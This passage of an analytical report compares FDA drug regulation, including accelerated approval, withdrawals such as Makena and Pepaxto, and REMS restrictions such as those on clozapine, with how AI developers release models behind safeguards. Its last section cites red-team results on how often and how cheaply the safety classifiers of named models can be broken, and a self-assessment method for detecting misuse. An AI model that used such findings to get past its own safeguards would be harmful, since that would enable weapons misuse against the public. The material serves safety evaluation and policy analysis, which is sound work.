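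The FDA approved Makena in 2011. After the second round of review, several reviewers had still opposed approval because they doubted that a confirmatory trial was feasible. The agency's statistician was the hardest to convince and agreed only in the third round, on the understanding that a trial after approval would settle most of the remaining concerns.

The reviewers were right to worry about the trial. It began recruiting in 2009 and took until 2018 to enrol about 1,700 women, most of them in Russia and Ukraine. American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. The trial found in 2019 that Makena had not improved the health of newborns or reduced premature births. The latter result contradicted the finding on which the FDA had based its approval.

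Removing the drug from the market took about four more years. An advisory committee voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The company refused to withdraw Makena voluntarily and argued for further study, because doctors had no other approved drug for these women. In October 2020, the FDA announced it intended to withdraw the approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which the agency did not hold for two years. A second committee then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ended the approval of Makena and its generic copies in April 2023.

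The close first vote helps explain why officials didn't act at once in 2019, but not the two-year wait for a hearing, during which women continued to take and pay for a drug that had failed its trial. Side effects included blood clots, depression and allergic reactions (Fortune, 2023).

Fortune described this as the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) counts the cancer drug Avastin in 2011 as the first. The two accounts probably differ because Avastin lost only its approval for breast cancer and stayed on sale for other cancers. Either way, the FDA had used its power at most twice in about 30 years. Other companies gave up their approvals once the agency made clear that it would otherwise act, so the threat often worked without a hearing, though it worked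 less well on a company that was prepared to fight.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, four months before Makena's withdrawal, Congress introduced the requirement for reports every 180 days and explicitly allowed the FDA to refuse approval until the confirmatory trial is under way. It also replaced the vague right to a hearing with a list of steps. The FDA must give notice and explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and let the public comment. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and none has yet considered the matter.

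In guidance from 2014, the FDA already expected companies either to have the trial under way at approval or to have agreed its final plan with the agency, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had also begun to demand a running trial from certain companies before Congress gave it the explicit power to do so. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reported that Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer centre, said a drug would not get accelerated approval without a running trial, even if it appeared safe and effective.

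A company could claim that a trial is "under way" by enrolling one patient the day before approval, and then slow down. In its January 2025 draft, the FDA therefore proposed three tests. The trial must have started enrolling patients, its completion date must reflect diligent work, and the company's progress and plans must make that date believable. The agency would look at how many patients have joined, how fast others are joining and how many hospitals are taking part. If it expects recruitment to become especially difficult once the drug is on sale, it may require the company to enrol everyone before approval.

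Makena's trial would have passed the first test in 2011, since it had been recruiting for more than a year, but it would probably have failed the third because there was so much doubt that the company could complete it.

A company can also use one trial for both provisional approval and confirmation. A preplanned early analysis of tumour shrinkage may support provisional approval. The same patients then stay in the trial until researchers can see whether the drug helps them live longer, so the company doesn't have to recruit for a second trial after the drug has become available.

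The draft allows exceptions. The FDA may not require a trial to be underway for some very rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection that has not yet broken out. If a company misses its own recruitment targets, the agency intends to consider why before deciding whether to approve the drug.

The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to the FDA. A companion document, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024), was still a draft in April 2026. Congress had wanted a draft on the new withdrawal procedure by June 2024, but the FDA didn't publish the companion document until that December. The FDA can use its new powers without final guidance, but companies are less certain how it will do so.

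The reform also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions on accelerated approval consistent. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications it must send to the council, but the FDA disagreed. That recommendation closed on 18 May 2026 without the FDA adopting it, according to the HHS OIG page on the audit. The FDA did adopt the other recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

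### The first use of the faster procedure

The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It had approved Pepaxto on 26 February 2021 based on a trial with no comparison group, in which the cancer responded in some of 97 very ill patients. The confirmatory trial was already so far along that the maker, Oncopeptides, submitted the main results ten weeks after the approval.

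FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) describes a confirmatory trial of 495 patients in which those on Pepaxto lived a median of about five months less than those on an older drug. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial also missed its main goal of delaying the cancer's growth. Oncopeptides, the drug's maker, then reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group and calculated that Pepaxto had delayed growth by 1.9 months. The FDA rejected this result because it departed from the analysis both sides had agreed on beforehand.

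The FDA warned doctors and patients in July 2021. In October, Oncopeptides asked the agency to withdraw the approval, and the agency cancelled an advisory committee meeting on the drug. Three months later, the company changed its mind. The committee met in September 2022 and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA gave formal notice of withdrawal on 7 July 2023, and Peter Marks, a senior official who had not taken part in the proposal, made the final decision on 23 February 2024. He rejected Oncopeptides' suggestion to keep Pepaxto on sale, perhaps for a smaller group of patients, while the company ran another study.

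By Tobolowsky and Butler's count, the new procedure took about seven months, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin. It was shorter partly because the committee had already met, so Oncopeptides could not ask for another meeting.

But the formal procedure was only the last part of the delay. More than 33 months passed between the first results and the withdrawal, 26 of them before the FDA gave notice. Within the procedure, almost five months passed between the company's meeting with Marks and the decision. Congress had set no time limit for any of the steps. A faster procedure does little for patients if officials wait two years to start it, although the agency may have needed some time after December 2022 to work out how to use its new powers.

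It is too early to tell whether the reform has reduced delays. Confirming a cancer drug typically takes about three years, so the first drugs approved under the new law have only recently reached that point. RAPS reported that Deshmukh and colleagues thought it important to monitor the law's effect and find out whether the FDA needs still more authority. Any before-and-after comparison will also have to account for changes that had already begun. The inspector general found in 2022 that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had happened since January 2021, before Congress acted.

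### Trials already running at approval

FDA officials have reported that both confirmations and withdrawals come years sooner when the confirmatory trial is already running at approval. This is the main evidence for the new rule. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that the trial had begun by approval for 100 of the 133 cancer uses that had reached a final outcome.

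Some of the difference comes from when the trials start. Suppose two companies each need five years for a trial. One starts two years before approval and reports results three years after it. The other starts a year after approval and reports six years after it. The first company's patients spend three fewer years taking an unproven drug.

That is an advantage if the drug would have reached the market on the same day anyway. But if the first company had to postpone its application by a year to get the trial going, patients also waited a year longer for the drug. If the drug works, some of them may have died waiting. Measuring the time from approval to the final decision leaves out this harm.

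The two groups of drugs also differ in ways other than the starting date, because nobody assigned companies at random to start early or late. A large company with a promising drug for a common cancer can afford a big trial before approval and will find patients quickly. If a small company is testing a drug for a rare disease, it may have neither the money nor the patients, and its trial would probably be slow whenever it began.

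*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials also finished sooner when they showed a high clinical benefit, after a median of 2.3 years compared with 3.9 years for the others. If companies start trials earlier for their best drugs, the early trials will look faster partly because the drugs are better. The 133 uses also exclude those still waiting for a decision, which may well include some with the slowest trials.

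Two Alzheimer's drugs show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Lecanemab removes the same plaques as aducanumab, and the same company helped develop both. The FDA approved lecanemab provisionally in January 2023 and permanently later that year. Its confirmatory trial had already succeeded before the provisional approval, and researchers had published the full results in November 2022. The company abandoned aducanumab's confirmatory trial unfinished, three years after that drug's approval. Starting the trial earlier would have produced a result sooner, but it might not have succeeded as lecanemab's did.

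To measure the effect of the rule itself, the FDA would have to require an early trial start for a random selection of drugs, which it is unlikely to do. A more practical test would compare similar drugs from just before and just after the agency began to insist that trials already be under way, and count the time from both the application and the approval.

Even without such a test, the case for requiring confirmatory trials to start early is fairly strong for common diseases. Recruitment gets harder once patients can obtain the drug from a doctor, as happened with Makena, and the FDA has more influence over a company that still needs its approval. The case is weaker where patients are few and the delay before approval would be long.

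### Approval that has to be renewed or expires

An American accelerated approval lasts until the FDA or the company ends it. A European conditional authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Japan can approve regenerative products, such as treatments made from living cells, for a fixed term of up to seven years, and the maker must apply again with better evidence before the term ends.

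| | United States | European Union | Japan (regenerative products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of provisional approval | No fixed end | One year, renewable | Fixed term of up to seven years |
| Who has to act for sales to continue | Nobody | The company, every year | The company, before the term ends |
| A product that lost approval | Makena | Ataluren | HeartSheet |
| Time from approval to loss | 12 years | More than 10 years | Almost 9 years |

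The European and Japanese rules, at least as written, put more pressure on the company, because its permission will expire unless it comes back with evidence. A US company that disputes a withdrawal can keep selling while the argument continues, so it benefits from delay.

The company can also keep selling in Europe while officials consider a renewal. Ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorisation in 2014, and the authorities renewed it year after year. In September 2023, the EMA's expert committee recommended against another renewal because later trials had failed to confirm that the drug worked. The company asked for a second opinion, and the European Commission, which makes the final decision, sent the case back to the committee in 2024. The Commission ended the authorisation only in March 2025, about 18 months after the first negative recommendation.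 That was quicker than the 30 months Makena took from the formal proposal, but annual renewal is a much weaker check than it sounds if a refusal can take 18 months.

Regulators can also extend a fixed term. In 2015, Japan approved HeartSheet, a patch of a patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, for five years, and it later extended the term to eight. In July 2024, an expert panel of the health ministry concluded that the maker, Terumo, had not shown that HeartSheet worked, and the product came off the market. Because the burden of proof was on Terumo, the panel only had to show that the company had not produced the evidence it had promised, not that the product was useless.

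OncLive reported that the FDA's withdrawal of Pepaxto's approval did not affect the drug's authorisation in the European Union. Regulators can reach different conclusions about the same drug, and they still have to make that judgment whatever the rules on renewal or expiry.

A strict expiry date would also have created a problem for Makena. A seven-year term from 2011 would have ended in 2018, a year before the trial's results came out. The FDA would have had to withdraw a drug that might have worked or extend its approval without knowing whether it did. Extending it would have been easier, but the agency could have attached a condition, such as a lower price or a final date, and the company would have had to accept it to keep selling. Once the trial had failed, a short extension would have run out without further action, and the company could not have sold Makena during the two years before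 the hearing.

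## How often safety restrictions on drugs are tightened, relaxed or removed

The dispute over Makena was about whether the drug worked. Regulators also restrict drugs that work but can cause serious harm, for example by requiring a blood test before a pharmacy dispenses the drug. Such rules resemble an AI developer's safeguards more closely than a confirmatory trial does, because the product stays on sale while the rules limit who can use it and how. When the FDA adds a warning to a drug, it typically does so within a few years of approval, but it has taken decades to lift some restrictions.

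### Warnings added after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 32% of them, or about 71, had at least one major safety action during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and issued 59 public safety notices. Only three drugs left the market. The first action on an affected drug came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Healio (2017).

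A newly discovered danger therefore nearly always led to a warning and hardly ever to the drug's removal from the market. Withdrawals for lack of proven benefit have been much more common among provisionally approved cancer drugs.

Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many safety actions as others, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews. This makes sense if the problem is thin evidence rather than speed, since accelerated approval relies on early data, whereas a short review may just mean that the data were clear. Drugs approved close to the agency's deadline also had more safety actions, perhaps because officials hurried or because those drugs were harder to assess.

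A larger study of 382 drugs approved from 1997 to 2016 found a smaller difference. According to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, drugs that went through any of the FDA's faster routes had 0.94 safety changes to their labels a year, compared with 0.68 for the rest, and changes to the most serious parts of their labels were 48% more frequent. Neither study proves that earlier approval caused the extra problems, because the faster routes are meant for serious diseases, for which doctors accept more toxic drugs.

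Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed a more recent group of cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases.

| Drugs followed | Number | Share with a safety action | What counted as an action | Safety withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new drugs, 2001–2010 | 222 | 32% | Boxed warnings, public notices, withdrawals | 3 |
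| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 69% | The same, plus ordinary label warnings | 2 |
| Rare-disease drugs, 1999–2018 | 214 | 69% | Any safety change to the label | 0 |

The figures in the last two rows are higher largely because they include milder warnings. Under the first row's definition, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) would have had a safety action, although researchers followed many of them for less time.

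The number of warnings also depends on how much safety data is collected. The FDA had told companies to analyse safety as part of their confirmatory work for 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, and 12 of these later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. New label warnings were more common among drugs that went on to full approval (26 of 33) than among those that lost their approval (3 of 11). The fully approved drugs stayed on sale, so more patients took them and companies collected more data. They were probably no more dangerous than the drugs that lost approval.

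These studies count only the warnings that regulators added, so they can't show how often regulators loosened a restriction. The best US record of loosening comes from a type of safety programme that the FDA can impose, revise and end.

### How a REMS works

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, is a programme for managing a specific danger of a drug, such as birth defects. Congress created these programmes in 2007 after a series of approved drugs turned out to have deadly side effects. The FDA can require one when it approves a drug, or later if new evidence of danger appears. The manufacturer has to design the programme, run it and report on how well it works.

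The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) describes three levels of requirement in these strategies (REMS). The mildest is a printed guide for patients, and the next is a plan for informing doctors, usually by letter. The strictest REMS restrict how the drug is used. They may allow only certified doctors to prescribe it or only certified pharmacies to dispense it, confine it to hospitals, require a test result before each prescription, or enrol every patient in a registry.

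The FDA may impose these restrictions only if it would otherwise reject the drug or take it off the market. Each restriction must address a specific serious risk listed on the label and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. By law, then, the FDA already has to weigh the harm of restricting a drug too much.

Companies normally have to assess a REMS after 18 months, three years and seven years. After three years, the FDA can stop asking for these assessments if it decides the company is managing the risk adequately, but the restrictions may continue. A REMS lasts until the FDA ends it.

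### How many have ended

The FDA approved 199 REMS between 2008 and 2011 and had ended 100 of them by the end of 2011. Whether it ended a REMS depended heavily on how strict the REMS was.

| Main requirement | Approved | Ended by the end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed guide for patients | 119 | 92 (77%) |
| Plan for informing doctors | 48 | 7 (15%) |
| Restrictions on use | 32 | 1 (3%) |

Most of the 92 endings in the first row changed very little for patients. The FDA at first required a REMS for every drug with a patient guide. In November 2011 it said it could require a guide on its own, so companies could keep the guide and drop the REMS.

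The pattern seems to have continued. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counted 63 drugs or drug classes with a REMS in May 2023, and 59 of them had restrictions on use, up from 31 at the end of 2011. The number with restrictions had therefore nearly doubled, while the total number of REMS had fallen by about a third. Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts*, reported that 67 of the 312 REMS ever created were still active, which means the FDA had ended almost four in five. That figure alone could overstate how often the FDA removes restrictions on use, because it includes REMS that had none.

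FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* lists more than 700 modifications to REMS programmes since 2008. That total combines stricter rules, looser rules and administrative changes, so it doesn't show whether rules were tightened more often than relaxed. It also doesn't show how long the programmes lasted.

FDA's *Have REMS Programs Reached Stable State 7 Years Post-Approval?* reports that 26 of the 60 REMS active in September 2022 were at least seven years old. Half of those 26 had gone through a major change since their seventh year, with 24 such changes in all.

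### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped enough. According to The Medical Letter (2025), doctors generally consider it the most effective antipsychotic, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can detect this early enough for a doctor to pause or stop the drug.

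Each manufacturer of clozapine originally ran its own patient registry. In September 2015 the FDA replaced these registries with a single shared safety programme, called a REMS (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacies had to see a patient's blood results before dispensing the drug. Within two months, the FDA extended the deadlines for certifying doctors and pharmacies so that patients would not lose access.

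By September 2023, the FDA was choosing not to enforce parts of the programme, and it announced a full re-evaluation. It paid for a study by Brigham and Women's Hospital of how people used clozapine and whether they had the required tests. It also worked with the Veterans Health Administration to measure how often neutropenia occurred, and used Sentinel, its drug safety monitoring system, to check how well doctors followed the testing schedule. Together, the studies covered 20 years of data.

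The FDA wanted to know whether clozapine's risk had changed since the agency approved the drug in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how thoroughly they tested patients' blood. FDA (2025) reports that the risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks of treatment but never disappears. Doctors understood the risk better than in 1989, and training and guidelines covered it much more widely. In November 2024, two advisory committees met jointly and concluded that patients still needed blood tests, but that doctors no longer had to report the results to a central programme for patients to be safe.

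In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the safety program (REMS) for clozapine, and it formally removed the program in June. It kept the boxed warning and still recommends the same blood tests. The decision came 17 months after the agency announced its re-evaluation, but about 35 years after it approved the drug.

The FDA removed the programme even though the danger remained, because doctors could manage the danger without it. A safety rule may become unnecessary because the people it governs have learned to act safely anyway, and studying the drug alone would not show this.

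External pressure probably mattered too. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credited "a long and determined advocacy effort". Patients and caregivers had told the advisory committees that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

### Fentanyl

The FDA moved towards stricter rules for fast-acting fentanyl products. These products deliver the opioid through the lining of the mouth and are meant to treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids regularly. A dose that these patients can tolerate may kill someone who is not used to opioids.

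A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General examined the REMS for these drugs from 2011 to 2017. The companies' reports suggested that they were not meeting all the goals, and the data on some goals were too poor to judge. From 2014 to 2017, the FDA asked for better data or did its own analysis. It didn't propose stricter rules until 2019, at least five years after its concerns began. The proposal called for doctors to document that a patient was already used to opioids, and for a patient registry to collect the missing data.

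Even this change was not stricter in every respect. The old goals said that only "appropriate patients", meaning those with sudden cancer pain, should receive the drugs. The new goals dropped that phrase, and the auditors worried that doctors might take the omission as permission to prescribe fentanyl for other kinds of pain.

The five-year delay shows a drawback of waiting for good evidence. The FDA wanted robust data before acting, so it spent years trying to improve the companies' reports while opioid deaths rose. The auditors concluded that a REMS is poorly suited to a fast-moving crisis. For a danger as severe as a fentanyl overdose, the agency could have tightened the rules on weaker evidence and relaxed them later if the registry showed the restrictions were unnecessary.

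The same audit covered longer-acting opioids, whose REMS was supposed to reduce overdoses, addiction and deaths. The FDA couldn't tell whether it did because the data were poor. In 2018 the agency changed the goals so that the programme would measure how many doctors took voluntary training instead of what happened to patients, which is much harder to measure. The inspector general recommended making the training compulsory, but the FDA disagreed.

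### Whether anyone has shown that the restrictions work

The first audit, in 2013, covered the FDA's reviews of 49 REMS. The agency later studied a similar question for its oldest active programmes.

| FDA's conclusion about the goals | 49 REMS in the 2013 audit | 26 older REMS in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 7 (14%) | 9 (35%) |
| Partly met | not reported | 4 (15%) |
| Not met | 21 (43%) | 4 (15%) |
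| Could not tell | 17 (35%) | 9 (35%) |
| No conclusion recorded | 4 (8%) | none |

The share meeting their goals was higher in 2022, but the 2022 group contains only programmes that had lasted at least seven years, so it leaves out every REMS that the FDA had ended. The share that the agency couldn't judge was the same in both groups. Five of the nine programmes it couldn't judge in 2022 had been meeting their goals at the previous review, but the FDA lacked the data to say whether they still were.

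The missing data were partly the companies' fault. In the 2013 audit, 23 of the 49 company assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested. FDA reviewers recommended telling only six of those companies that their assessments were incomplete. The FDA also had no power to penalise companies for these omissions. The auditors recommended that it ask Congress for that power, and the HHS Office of Inspector General did not close the recommendation as implemented until March 2025.

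Asking for more data does not necessarily reveal whether a restriction works, because a company can report how many pharmacies it certified and how many letters it sent without showing whether fewer patients were injured. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* counted 674 measures in the assessment plans for 23 REMS. The average was 29 each, and one programme had 71.

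Meeting its goal doesn't show that a restriction works. If the goal is to inform doctors of a risk, the programme succeeds when they can answer questions about it, even if they prescribe as before. If the goal is to prevent injuries and few occur, they might have been just as rare without the programme. Researchers need to compare patients under the restriction with similar patients who are free of it, which is difficult when it applies to everyone in the country from the same day. In the opioid audit, the FDA lacked data from before the programmes began and couldn't separate their effects from those of other efforts to reduce opioid abuse.

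Researchers can sometimes test part of a programme more rigorously without removing it for everyone. The REMS for the abortion drug mifepristone requires patients to read and sign an agreement form. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a randomised trial in which patients who answered questions about the treatment after signing the form knew no more than those who answered before seeing it. The form may add little because clinics have already explained the treatment. The trial measured knowledge, not injuries, and did not test the programme's other rules.

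*Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* says that little is known about how much the strictest programmes make drug use safer or improve health. Still, a rule that keeps a drug known to cause birth defects away from pregnant women very likely prevents some harm. The benefit of the paperwork around such rules is less certain, because it may add little to what careful doctors already do.

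### What over-restriction costs patients

The clozapine committees distinguished the blood test from the duty to report its result. Suppose 100,000 people would benefit from a drug, and testing prevents 50 deaths a year from its side effects. If doctors would order 90% of the tests without a compulsory programme, the programme itself prevents only five of those deaths. Suppose also that its paperwork stops 5,000 people from getting the drug, and that going without it raises their yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 500. The programme then causes ten deaths a year and prevents five, even though the testing itself is clearly worthwhile.

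These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. In its announcement, the FDA said that the programme could impede access to clozapine and that it expects access to improve without it, but it didn't estimate how many people went untreated. A death from neutropenia appears in medical records, but nobody files a report when paperwork deters a doctor from prescribing clozapine, so the harm from restricting a drug is easier to overlook than the harm from the drug itself.

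The burden is more visible with CAR-T therapies, in which doctors engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack blood cancer. These treatments can cause dangerous inflammation and nerve problems. Under their REMS, patients had to stay near a treatment centre for four weeks and avoid driving for eight. For someone who lived hours away, this could mean a month away from home and work. In June 2025 the FDA ended the programme for six such therapies and cut both periods to two weeks (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*). The agency thought this would especially help people in rural areas.

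The FDA based this change on hospitals' experience since the first approval in 2017 and on side-effect reports that had stayed consistent over time. It kept the boxed warning, and manufacturers still have to follow patients for 15 years to look for later cancers and other long-term harm, so the agency can keep learning about the risk after dropping the restriction.

### What evidence changes a restriction

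Reports of harm can be enough for the FDA to impose a new restriction. For example, it required a REMS for Wellbutrin after reports of suicide-related events in people taking it to stop smoking. The FDA imposed 125 of the 199 early REMS after the drug was on sale. Some of these responded to newly discovered dangers, while others converted restrictions that predated the REMS system.

Relaxing a restriction usually takes much more evidence, because the FDA has to be confident that harm will stay low without it. The agency long required strict pregnancy precautions for endothelin receptor antagonists, which mainly treat high blood pressure in the lungs, because the drugs had caused birth defects in animals. Over two decades, some patients became pregnant while taking them, but their babies did not show the pattern of defects seen in the animals, according to FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist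 REMS Information*. In 2025 the FDA removed the pregnancy rules from the REMS for all of these drugs, though the label still says that pregnant patients should not take them. It kept the rules meant to prevent liver damage for two of the drugs.

The more pregnancies those rules prevented, the less evidence the FDA had about whether the rules were needed. If no patient had become pregnant, the agency would have had only the animal studies to go on and might have kept the restriction indefinitely. Researchers who want to relax such a rule have to rely on accidental exposures or experience with similar products.

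In the most recent change, on 23 November 2026, the FDA told the makers of thalidomide and two related cancer drugs to simplify their REMS, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). All three drugs can cause severe birth defects. Some patients will be able to take the required pregnancy tests at home, and the makers will drop several surveys. The FDA made the change because it had already allowed this flexibility for iberdomide, a newer drug in the group that it approved in August. Patients must still take the same number of tests, and pharmacies still need a negative result before dispensing the drugs. The existing rules remain in force until the FDA approves the revised programmes.

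Restrictions can also change for reasons largely unrelated to new evidence. The FDA gradually eased its 2011 REMS for mifepristone, and in January 2023 it permanently dropped the rule that patients had to collect the drug in person. Louisiana sued in October 2025, arguing that the change was unlawful and interfered with the state's power to regulate abortion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Supreme Court Restores Access to Mifepristone*. A federal court in Virginia found that the FDA had restricted the drug too much, according to O'Neill Institute's *Virginia District Court Rules FDA Unlawfully Restricted Abortion Pill Access* (2026). Politics may also help explain why the FDA ended the clozapine, CAR-T and several pregnancy programmes within five months of each other in 2025, although it had begun reviewing the clozapine programme in 2023.

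It is harder to say how often a restriction survives only because nobody has measured its effect. The closest figure is the share of programmes whose results the FDA couldn't judge, which was 35% both in the 2013 audit and among the older programmes in 2022. Some of those restrictions may be saving lives, but when a company submits poor data, the FDA lacks the evidence to relax the rule, so the rule stays by default. Clozapine's rules changed after the FDA paid for research itself. The studies drew on 20 years of data, so the agency could probably have started them much earlier.

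## How far the drug evidence applies to AI releases

A safety classifier does much the same job as the old rule that pharmacies had to see a blood test result before dispensing clozapine. Other parts of the drug system have only rough equivalents in AI, or none.

| Part of the drug system | Closest AI counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint | Red-team result | Well: both stand in for an outcome that appears only later |
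| Confirmatory trial | Misuse and miss rates measured after release | Partly: no regulator agrees the test in advance |
| Agreed date for finishing the trial | No counterpart | – |
| REMS | Classifier and trusted access | Well |
| Legal duty not to burden access unduly | No counterpart | – |
| Side-effect reports | Incident and jailbreak reports | Partly: successful attackers don't report |
| Withdrawal | Suspension | Partly: no settled criteria or procedure |
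| Yearly renewal in Europe | No counterpart | – |

Researchers can check a surrogate endpoint by comparing many trials. If the drugs that shrink tumours most also lengthen life most, shrinkage is a useful surrogate for survival. The same check for AI would compare many models to see whether those that took red teams longest to break were misused less after release. Developers don't publish the misuse figures needed for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how well red-team results predict misuse.

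*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a confirmatory trial. After each answer, Anthropic's system prompts the model to assess the conversation. The model produces a short assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

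Suppose users have a million conversations and the stronger classifier would flag 100 of them. Self-assessment would flag 78 of those along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers need the urgency score to decide which to read.

Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can learn from public use about missed attacks as well as needless blocks. But the 78% is a share of the conversations another classifier flagged, so it leaves out any that both systems missed, whereas a drug trial counts every death, expected or not. Anthropic also decided what to measure and when to publish it, while a drug company has to agree the plan with the FDA.

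A developer can count every request its classifier blocks, which makes a classifier easier to study in this respect than a REMS, where nobody can know how many prescriptions the paperwork discouraged doctors from writing.

### Five differences between drugs and AI models

A cancer patient who takes a provisionally approved drug bears most of the risk, stands to gain most of the benefit, and can refuse. The victims of a misused model are mostly strangers who never agreed to the risk. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. The victims' lack of consent weakens the case for early release, because much of the appeal of accelerated approval is that very ill people may choose to take a chance. It also strengthens the case for broad safeguards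 on any model released early, because needless blocks mostly inconvenience users, who also benefit from early access. Strangers can benefit from early release too, for instance when a programmer uses the model to repair software that millions of people run.

Attackers also adapt, and unlike tumours that become resistant to a drug, they can learn from published results and from each other. A drug that helped patients in a 2026 trial will probably help similar patients in 2036, but a red-team result from 2026 may be out of date as soon as someone publishes a new technique. A developer releasing a model on red-team evidence therefore has weaker grounds than the drug comparison suggests, and has to keep testing after release rather than rely on one successful test. Delaying release to run longer laboratory tests doesn't remove this problem, because those results go out of date too.

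Developers can change a classifier quickly, which favours early release. A drug company can't alter a molecule after approval, and confirmation of the typical US cancer drug took about three years. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier within about two weeks of the Amazon report and replaced its biology filter two months after launch. Mistakes in either direction therefore need not last long, though a quick fix doesn't help people already harmed by an attack.

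Quick changes are also risky because a developer can loosen a safeguard as fast as it can tighten one, and each change makes earlier tests less relevant. The FDA's rules for medical devices include a tool that fits this problem in AI better than anything in its drug rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI, describes the agency's "predetermined change control plans" for devices that contain AI and keep changing after they go on sale. The maker tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. An AI developer could similarly announce at launch that it will unblock clinical questions once a new classifier catches at least 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 harmful requests.

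The developer also holds most of the data. Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA can examine the results, and hospitals and insurers keep separate records. Outside researchers used Medicare's records to calculate the costs and benefits of early access to cancer drugs. Outsiders have nothing similar for Fable 5. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data needed after release into three kinds: where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents occur and with what effects. A developer has much of the first two kinds, but victims, police and companies that have been attacked hold most of the third.

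This concentration of data could make follow-up better than it is for drugs, because no drug company can observe every patient who takes its pill. But in practice it weakens the case for early release, since the public has to rely on the developer's account of what the data show. Anthropic may also lose access to some of the data as its business customers start to keep their own logs.

Outsiders can still attack a public model and publish the results, which independently measures how often its safeguards miss harmful requests, though not actual misuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for chemical and biological weapons across 54 models. In its chemical test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

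Finally, rivals may release similar abilities anyway, in which case one developer's delay protects people only until the rival's launch. The research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measuring what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Attackers who can get what they need from one of the less protected models have little reason to work for weeks on breaking Fable 5's safeguards.

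If a rival model offers the same help, the case for releasing a model is stronger, but the case for blocking so much on it is weaker because a block achieves little. Both effects depend on the rival being equally capable, since an attacker who breaks Grok 4.5's safeguards gets only what Grok 4.5 can do.

This reasoning can also lead developers to cause avoidable harm. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. The first release would cause expected harm of 100, and the second would add only 10 because attackers would already have a model to use. Each company expects the other to release, so each can say that its own release adds only 10. Together they cause expected harm of 110, all of which they could have avoided by both waiting.

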